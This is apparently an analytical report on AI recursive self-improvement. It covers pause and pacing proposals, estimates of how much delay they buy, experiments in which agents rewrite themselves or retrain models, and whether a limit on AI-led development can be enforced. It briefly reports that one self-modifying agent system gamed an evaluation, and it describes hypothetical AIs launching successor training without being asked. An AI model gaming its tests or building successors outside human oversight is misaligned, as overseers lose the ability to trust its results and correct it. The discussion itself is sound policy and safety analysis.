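Vinge's objection to all of these is that somebody else will go ahead. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a plan that allows for this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Under this plan, the United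 States could pause without first proving that China will cooperate, but it would lose part of its lead while finding out.

People can reject the claim that AGI is inevitable without supporting a full pause. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues that building AGI is a choice rather than a result of physical law, but its author doubts that a pause on all frontier development is feasible and looks for more limited policies.

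### Proposals to slow down

In its June call for an option to slow or pause frontier development, Anthropic wrote that it expected to use the option itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in several countries would all have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree beforehand on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought this was possible in principle but harder than nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. It could pause alone immediately, but thought this would mostly change which company was in front.

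The letter from employees of frontier companies likewise asked for the tools to slow down but did not ask for a slowdown. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue for preparing now. Preparation is easier to agree on than restraint because it commits nobody to slowing down. It also has to come before restraint. Anthropic notes that earlier systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build, so a government that waited until it was alarmed might have no way to check whether anyone else had stopped.

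In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown, having previously asked only for the option to slow down. He had earlier dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. He gave two reasons for his new position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that, within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

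He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This would need government support because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't come strictly in that order.

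Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it doesn't apply to institutions. If arms control needs decades of preparation, three more years would have helped the people who now have to design inspections in a hurry.

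His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, says a law should include risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It also proposes two measures that would directly restrict progress. The first is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period. The second would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no values for these thresholds.

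Anthropic took some smaller steps immediately. It put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. The company also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Both versions allow safety research with the new model from the first day.

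On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to revise those limits over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Amodei's waiting period would apply to every large advance even if nothing had gone wrong, whereas a company that could meet OpenAI's conditions quickly might not slow down at all.

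Amodei's final aim is closer to Bengio's than the words "pace" and "ban" suggest. He calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company, and describes the waiting period as a way to prevent it. They disagree mainly over whether a delay after each new model would keep people in charge or the law should prohibit full recursive self-improvement outright.

### How much time slowing would gain

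Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. His own measures would gain much less time. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one run without stopping its research, so its staff and models can keep improving their methods and use the improvements in the run that starts in January.

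Waiting periods do better. The first two columns of results below come from Lifland, and the last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
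| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. For example, a company that finished a better model every month would do its research with the model from two months earlier, which would slow it far less than stopping for two months. All the estimates are very uncertain and come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm them. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which Congress is unlikely to achieve.

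The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks.

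Anthropic's steps clearly don't gain the year or two that Amodei wants, when judged by how long they delay new capabilities, which is the right measure for that goal. But Anthropic also postponed the run to protect its model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. According to Diario TI, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to move more than a hundred others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Six weeks of such work could matter even if the next model's abilities arrive only three days late.

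A longer slowdown might let China catch up with the United States. Amodei argues that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough.

That lead may be more secure than it looks, because Chinese companies get some of their speed from following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy methods that others have already paid to test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it couldn't follow so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Each step up in capability also takes several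 times more computing power than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their computing power and lose less of their lead than one might expect. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' inputs would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If that is right, the United States could slow down for some months without an agreement, though not for the years that Lifland has in mind.

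### Asking for restraint while racing

People who agree on little else have criticized Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* quotes David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, who complained that the company warns self-improvement could end humanity but races ahead anyway. "In other words, you want the government to save us from... you," he wrote. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take.

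In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it was a competitive advantage. The institute also pointed out that Anthropic had dropped earlier promises to pause unsafe development. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked the company to immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and to push for a law requiring its competitors to stop too.

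The timing of Anthropic's statements encouraged suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June call came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found that the company's October filing had listed the training delay as a risk to investors a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for training to resume.

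The warning could still be true, just as a tobacco company can be right that smoking causes cancer while it continues to sell cigarettes. The charge counts against leaving restraint to the companies, but Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough and wants mandatory rules. The charge also doesn't settle whether Anthropic slows the race down or speeds it up. Amodei thinks a leading company can set an example that others must match to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to race too. He thinks its example is good but nowhere near good enough to justify that.

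Tech Trenches dismissed the June promise, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it because some rival would always refuse to pause. But a conditional promise is empty only as long as nobody matches it or can verify it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that by September Elon Musk had written "Dario is right," and Altman had agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too.

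Verification is further behind. Evaluators inside a company could in principle see whether a training run started late, or whether a team had used a new model for forbidden research on day three. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Satisfying suspicious rivals would presumably require more thorough inspections than the ones companies now find awkward.

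### Who would gain power

Large companies may also welcome safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which critics call regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this accusation in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that regulation designed for companies with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who could switch it off.

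Amodei's proposal partly answers the first complaint. It would apply only to frontier companies, keep them liable for harm they cause, and leave states free to pass stricter laws. A small video company would have nothing to file. But a newcomer would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and by then the established companies would know the inspectors and have helped write the tests. On the other hand, slowing the leaders makes it easier for others to catch up, so it doesn't necessarily entrench them.

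The worry about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can block a training run could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. A strict international halt would need even more control, since somebody would have to supervise most of the world's advanced chips. A slowdown can also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else if companies keep building models they don't release. During its waiting periods, for example, Anthropic has a model better than any its customers can use.

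These dangers have to be weighed against the dangers of carrying on. If self-improvement works as Good described, the first company to achieve it could pull far ahead of every competitor and perhaps every government, and the AI itself might end up with the power. A legislature can reform an agency it created. This is a much stronger argument for rules with published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date than for an agreement that the leading companies negotiate among themselves.

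### Slowing down to make shaping work

Many people who want to slow AI down also want to shape it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes the basic argument that safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. Developers will fail if they lack the time at each stage to make the next one safe. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would use the extra months to run the companies more carefully, improve alignment, learn what happens inside models and test them for longer. All of these would help someone trying to give AI systems goals that last.

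Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in control by using aligned AI systems to monitor the rest and keep them from becoming dangerous. His plan is mostly shaping, with some outside enforcement. *Being Against Handoverism* points out that even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. If new models arrive faster than anyone can align the monitors, the monitors become another risk.

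A waiting period gives safety researchers the first use of every new model, a benefit not included in the delay estimates. For 60 to 90 days, the company's most capable system could look for flaws in its own training or test ways to keep a successor's goals intact, but couldn't work on making that successor stronger. The benefit depends on an honest distinction between safety and capability research, and Tech Trenches is right that for now the company decides which is which. Outside incentives, such as enforceable contracts with AI systems, would also take time to set up.

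Slowing can also damage the shaping strategy. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Suppose, for illustration, that things have a 70% chance of going well at full speed. A slowdown would raise this to 85% if careful developers kept their lead, but lower it to 50% if a careless one overtook them. Slowing is then safer as long as the chance of being overtaken is below about 43%. If the slowdown is so short that it raises the chance of success only to 72%, that threshold falls to about 9%. Supporters of pacing and supporters of racing could agree on this calculation and still disagree about policy, because they estimate the probabilities differently.

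Amodei and the people who want a halt disagree about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants nobody to build an AI that could threaten humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei hasn't explained why he is confident or how he would find out in time if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If it would, Amodei's objection is about feasibility, and inspections or a treaty could meet it. If not, he is relying on his belief that shaping will work.

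## How far the capability has already spread

Inspections or a treaty could work only if they had to cover a manageable number of people. Step 1 of the argument for designing around self-modification holds that the capability has already spread too widely for that. This is true of modifying instructions and scaffolds, and it is becoming true of retraining small models, but only a few companies can build frontier models.

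### Agents that rewrite their own programs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The agent can rewrite its own Python code, including its tools and the steps it follows, but it can't touch the model's weights. Each round works like this:

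1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and having many children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten coding tasks, and it gets more if it does well.
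5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds of self-modification, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own solutions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes but was never updated itself. This version did worse, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents, a small-scale example of recursion in Yampolskiy's strict sense.

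These scores are now outdated. According to Anthropic, models went from low single digits to nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench within two years, so anyone who switched to a newer model gained more than the Darwin Gödel Machine did in 80 rounds of rewriting itself. Changes to the scaffold spread easily, but much of an agent's ability comes from the model inside it, which this system did not change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such agents could one day rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but they didn't try this because it takes so much computing power. The agents also couldn't change how the system chose parent agents or kept its archive.

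Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, while people oversaw them and every change was recorded. The system still gamed one of its evaluations. The researchers then released the code, so anyone who can program and pay for access to a model can run it. Testing is the expensive part because every new agent has to work through real coding tasks, so weak agents were tested on only ten.

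Most people who use self-modifying agents don't need to run a benchmark or keep an archive. OpenClaw, an open-source agent from 2026, edits its own instruction files as it works for its owner, and nobody necessarily checks whether the edits help. Coding agents in general have also spread fast. Anthropic's economic researchers found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Their study covered about 235,000 users of Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. Few of those users were trying to build a self-improving system, but a coding agent that can edit a user's files can usually edit its own notes too.

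So step 1 is correct for this layer. To stop agents from editing their own instructions, a government would have to search an enormous number of private computers for text files.

### Retraining models that others have built

Companies build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, which takes most of the computing power. In post-training, further training on selected examples and graded tasks teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems. A group that downloads an open-weight model gets the results of pretraining for free and pays only for post-training.

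AI agents can now do much of the second stage. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) left agents to improve the reasoning of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights. In each round, eight identical agents worked in parallel. One reran the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance, while the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. They edited the code, launched the training runs, fixed crashes and tested the results. A supervising agent then used a summary of the evidence to rewrite the plan for the next round.

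After four rounds over several weeks without human help, the model scored 0.86 on the public leaderboard of an NVIDIA logic-puzzle competition. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. It read the leaderboard after every round, so it had repeated feedback from the test that produced its final score. Human entrants could read the leaderboard too, so the ranking is fair, but the model might do less well on puzzles that weren't used to guide its training.

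Shi and colleagues consider another result more important. In the later rounds, the agents pushed the score on their own internal test to a record 0.93 or 0.94, while the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The supervising agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading and began asking for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score, such as cutting back on kinds of puzzle that were too common in the training data. Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The supervising agent did work out how to respond to the gap between the two scores, but it was following fixed rules that people had written and it couldn't edit. The rules required it to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch that gap.

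People had also built and checked the code that every round started from. The puzzle-solving model took no part in running the experiments. The system therefore shows AI agents training another model without supervision, an important part of recursive self-improvement, but not a model building its own more capable successor. The team later ran the same process on models with 120 billion and 550 billion weights. The runs finished, but there were no human entries at those sizes to compare the results with.

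Smaller models need much less equipment. *TrainExplorer* (2026) includes results from PostTrainBench, which tests how well an agent can turn a raw model into a useful one. The scores below are for a model with about four billion weights, and are weighted averages over seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine.

| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the raw model) | 4.5 |
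| Claude Code running on Kimi K3 | 30.3 |
| Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 |
| Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 |
| The model's own developers | 44.8 |

The best of these agents closed 79% of the gap between the raw model and the official version. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.8, so a group could close most of that gap without permission from any AI company. Some odd failures don't show up in the averages, though. For example, the model that Kimi K3 trained scored 76% on school mathematics but zero on a test of using software tools.

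In *EvoMaster* (2026), an agent trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer hard science questions. The first version scored zero on a small trial because the model had learned to copy out the instructions instead of answering. The agent found the fault, changed the format of the training examples and finished after 50 recorded steps with a score of 30%. Guessing would have earned 25% because each question has four options, so although the agent was good at repairing its own mistake, it hadn't taught the model much science.

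Training every weight of a model by a common method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight. A model with four billion weights therefore needs about 64 gigabytes, which fits on one data-centre chip that anybody can rent by the hour. A model with thirty billion needs about 480 gigabytes, or at least four of the H200 chips that Shi and colleagues used, before counting memory for the data. Methods that train only a small part of the model need less memory. Experiments also take longer as models grow. Karpathy's autoresearch allows five minutes for each run, and Shi and colleagues estimate that running one of their own experiments takes very roughly a thousand times as much work.

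Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gives small groups another shortcut, but only while somebody else keeps producing stronger models to copy. It spreads the results of frontier research much more widely than the ability to do that research.

Live Science describes a scale for self-improving AI that Chinese researchers proposed in September 2026. At Level 1, people lead development. At higher levels, the system increasingly finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and eventually it improves its own method of improvement. A-Evolve-Training did some of the fixing and revised its own search plan, but within rules people set. The researchers behind the scale accept that building and testing each successor could cost more than the improvement is worth. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford expects a gradual handover, with no obvious "last"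 model built by humans. That would make it hard to say when any group had acquired the full capability.

Peter Bentley, who objected that a system must also improve its hardware, thinks experiments like A-Evolve-Training are not a route to RSI. He calls the idea that AI systems will start generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He points out that programs that refine themselves in response to feedback are decades old, and that the hard part is doing the research needed to create a more capable successor. He is right about the history, but the Amazon agents did more of a researcher's job than his comparison suggests. They wrote new code, debugged it and chose among different kinds of experiment, whereas older programs adjusted themselves within a search that people had laid out in advance.

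### Inside a frontier company

The most detailed public figures on frontier development come from Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. The average engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. The company also reports that Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

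In one test, Anthropic asks every new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without changing what the code does. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number itself, and Anthropic warns against reading 52 as a speed-up of real training.

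Another experiment gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. That was roughly ten times as long as the two researchers had, if they worked normal hours. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the method the agents found didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. $18,000 is not much for research, so a small funded team with access to a similar model could afford to do the same.

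Claude is less good at deciding where research should go, though it can often improve on a researcher's mistake. Anthropic gave its models 129 cases in which a researcher had gone off course and asked for a better next step. A Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In a separate set of 127 cases in which the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

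Amdahl's law shows why these weaker abilities matter so much. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose Claude can do 80% of the work of AI development 52 times as fast. The whole process would then be only about 4.6 times as fast, and it could never exceed five times, however fast Claude became. Automating 95% of the work would raise that limit to twenty times.

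### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the overall effect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

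The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

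METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up, although their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed.

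Anthropic's employees report much bigger gains. In October, users of its best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company to the same degree. Such polls were already in doubt in the spring, when the typical answer was four times. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, if that number is right, Anthropic should be equally happy to give up AI and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the models were worth that much.

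The largest weakness of METR's study is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the original ran to about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that a full account of what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, the methods of accelerated research haven't yet spread, and Anthropic is deliberately keeping it that way.

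Even Anthropic's own account was out of date. The company had set a warning line at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and in August it said it didn't believe its models had reached that line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders couldn't see the acceleration partly because Anthropic hadn't released its strongest models. With only the models covered in an earlier company document, the estimated speedup was 1.7 times.

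METR saw no obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has the same limitation. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and has lately doubled roughly every four months. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure with the tasks it had. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that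 the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally, but she still concluded that her forecast from less than two months earlier had been much too cautious.

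The November update also included tasks that a computer can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks this difference undermines the case for RSI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), he argues that recent progress owes much to training that rewards answers a computer can check. Such training makes models better at code and mathematics, but not necessarily at choosing a research question. He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone that howls when placed next to its own speaker, and he expects the systems to converge on the same few ideas unless they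 get new information from outside.

Salvaggio's best evidence is a study that gave agents the research questions from papers people had written but not yet published. The agents had to design and run their own experiments, and the human researchers then graded their work. The agents could handle the technical setup of an experiment, but they ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had clearly failed. A-Evolve-Training is a partial counterexample, since it detected that its approach had stopped working. But it had a leaderboard that showed this, which supports Salvaggio's point that the quality of the outside signal matters. His argument is weaker against a company where people still supply that signal, and Anthropic has become faster under that arrangement.

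Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do there. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave the METR-based estimates about four and three times as long.

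Even a 33-fold gap would close in about 20 months if real-work horizons doubled every four months. Naam's more important claim is therefore that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts imply. This fits his earlier argument that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself, so its gains would shrink like those of Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program. But four months is a short record, and researchers tend to give harder jobs to better models, which can hold the success rate down even as the models improve.

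METR and Naam could both be right. A company can double its pace by handing thousands of short tasks to its models, even if those models fail at most jobs that would take an expert a day. That would be what Ball calls weak recursion, and it could go on for a long time without turning into strong recursion.

### Who can do what

The evidence sorts the different kinds of self-modification roughly as follows.

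| Change | Who can make it now | What would put it in more hands |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an agent's instructions, memory and tools | Anyone with a computer and access to a model | Nothing more is needed |
| Retraining a model with a few billion weights | A skilled person who can rent a chip | Agents that reliably match the official version for users with no training in the field |
| Retraining a model with tens of billions of weights or more | A funded team with a cluster of chips | A repeat of the Amazon result without expert-built starting code, at a price an individual could pay |
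| Training a new frontier model | A handful of companies | An outside group that matches a current frontier model with a small fraction of the computing power |
| Planning and building a more capable successor without people | Nobody, on the public evidence | A frontier company's AI that chooses its own research directions and produces a better model than people would have |

Better software could quickly move a task up this table. Someone with the chips to retrain a 30-billion-weight model might lack only the expertise, and an open-weight agent that supplied it would be available to everyone at once. The four-billion-weight results suggest that agents are already supplying this expertise for small models. A convincing demonstration would use tests the agents had never seen, because they can too easily overfit to a leaderboard they can check after every round.

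Training a frontier model is different because it takes a lot of computing power as well as knowledge. If somebody leaked a complete recipe for Anthropic's next model, along with an agent able to follow it, a small group still couldn't carry it out without the compute, which is why many proposals for limits concentrate on chips. Access could widen as methods become more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about ten chips in ten years. If it fell by a factor of ten every year, that would take only three years. The leading companies would presumably have more capable models by then, but a model can be dangerous without being the best.

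A frontier company could also spread the capability itself by releasing the weights of a model that could do most AI research. Far more than thousands of people could then study and alter the model. They would still need chips to build a successor, but many more groups could use the model to find cheaper ways to build one. Evidence that open-weight models had caught up in research judgement, and not just in coding, would therefore support step 1 more strongly than another count of people running coding agents.

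## Whether a limit on self-improvement can be defined and enforced

A company can obey a limit on self-improvement only if it can tell when it is about to cross that limit. Someone must also be able to detect breaches, and developers must expect to lose more than they gain by cheating. The small number of frontier companies makes detection and enforcement easier, but it doesn't make the limit easier to define.

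### Who controls the next model

Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, would forbid companies from letting AI run the development of its successors "with no or little practical human oversight", and he wants laws to enforce this worldwide. Companies could still use AI as a tool for making better AI, which he calls weak recursion.

Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year or so than ever before, and make the top systems more dangerous in fields such as cryptography and chemistry. But he sees benefits in the same abilities. The software flaws a model finds already existed, and hostile governments may already know about them. Skill in synthetic biology is dangerous but also necessary for new medicines. He would handle these risks by requiring the largest companies to give outside evaluators access, report worrying incidents even when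 nobody was harmed, and submit to audits.

He worries that campaigners against self-improvement will repeat what he sees as the climate movement's mistake of moving from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. The comparison also shows a weakness in his own proposal, because nobody has an instrument that measures human control the way inspectors can measure carbon emissions.

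Consider five cases, in which people leave more and more to the AI:

1. An engineer writing a training program accepts suggestions from a coding assistant.
2. A researcher designs an experiment, and an agent writes the code, runs it overnight and reports the result.
3. A researcher asks for a model that reasons better, and agents spend weeks choosing and running the experiments.
4. An AI proposes the research programme and the design of the next model, and a manager approves both after reading a one-page summary.
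5. An AI decides that a better successor would be useful, sets the research goals and starts the training run without being asked.

Ball's line clearly permits the first two cases, probably permits the third, and clearly forbids the fifth. Amazon's A-Evolve-Training worked roughly like the third case, and people had set its goal and written the rules it couldn't change.

The fourth case is the hard one because Ball wants humans to have real control, and a court would struggle to tell that from nominal control. The manager could refuse a proposal, but would be relying on evidence the AI chose and a summary it wrote. Even fifty approvals in a row would prove little, since all fifty proposals may have been good. A regulator could learn more by secretly adding a few deliberately bad proposals to see whether the manager rejects them. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures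 of weapons to X-ray images.

How much research a limit on self-improvement would stop depends on its wording. *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90% of it. A ban on AI taking part would stop almost all of that research, while a ban on AI leading it would stop about a quarter. A ban on AI controlling the whole development of its successors might not stop any yet, because people still direct the research. The percentages also depend on what Anthropic counts as leading, and a company facing a penalty would have a reason to count differently.

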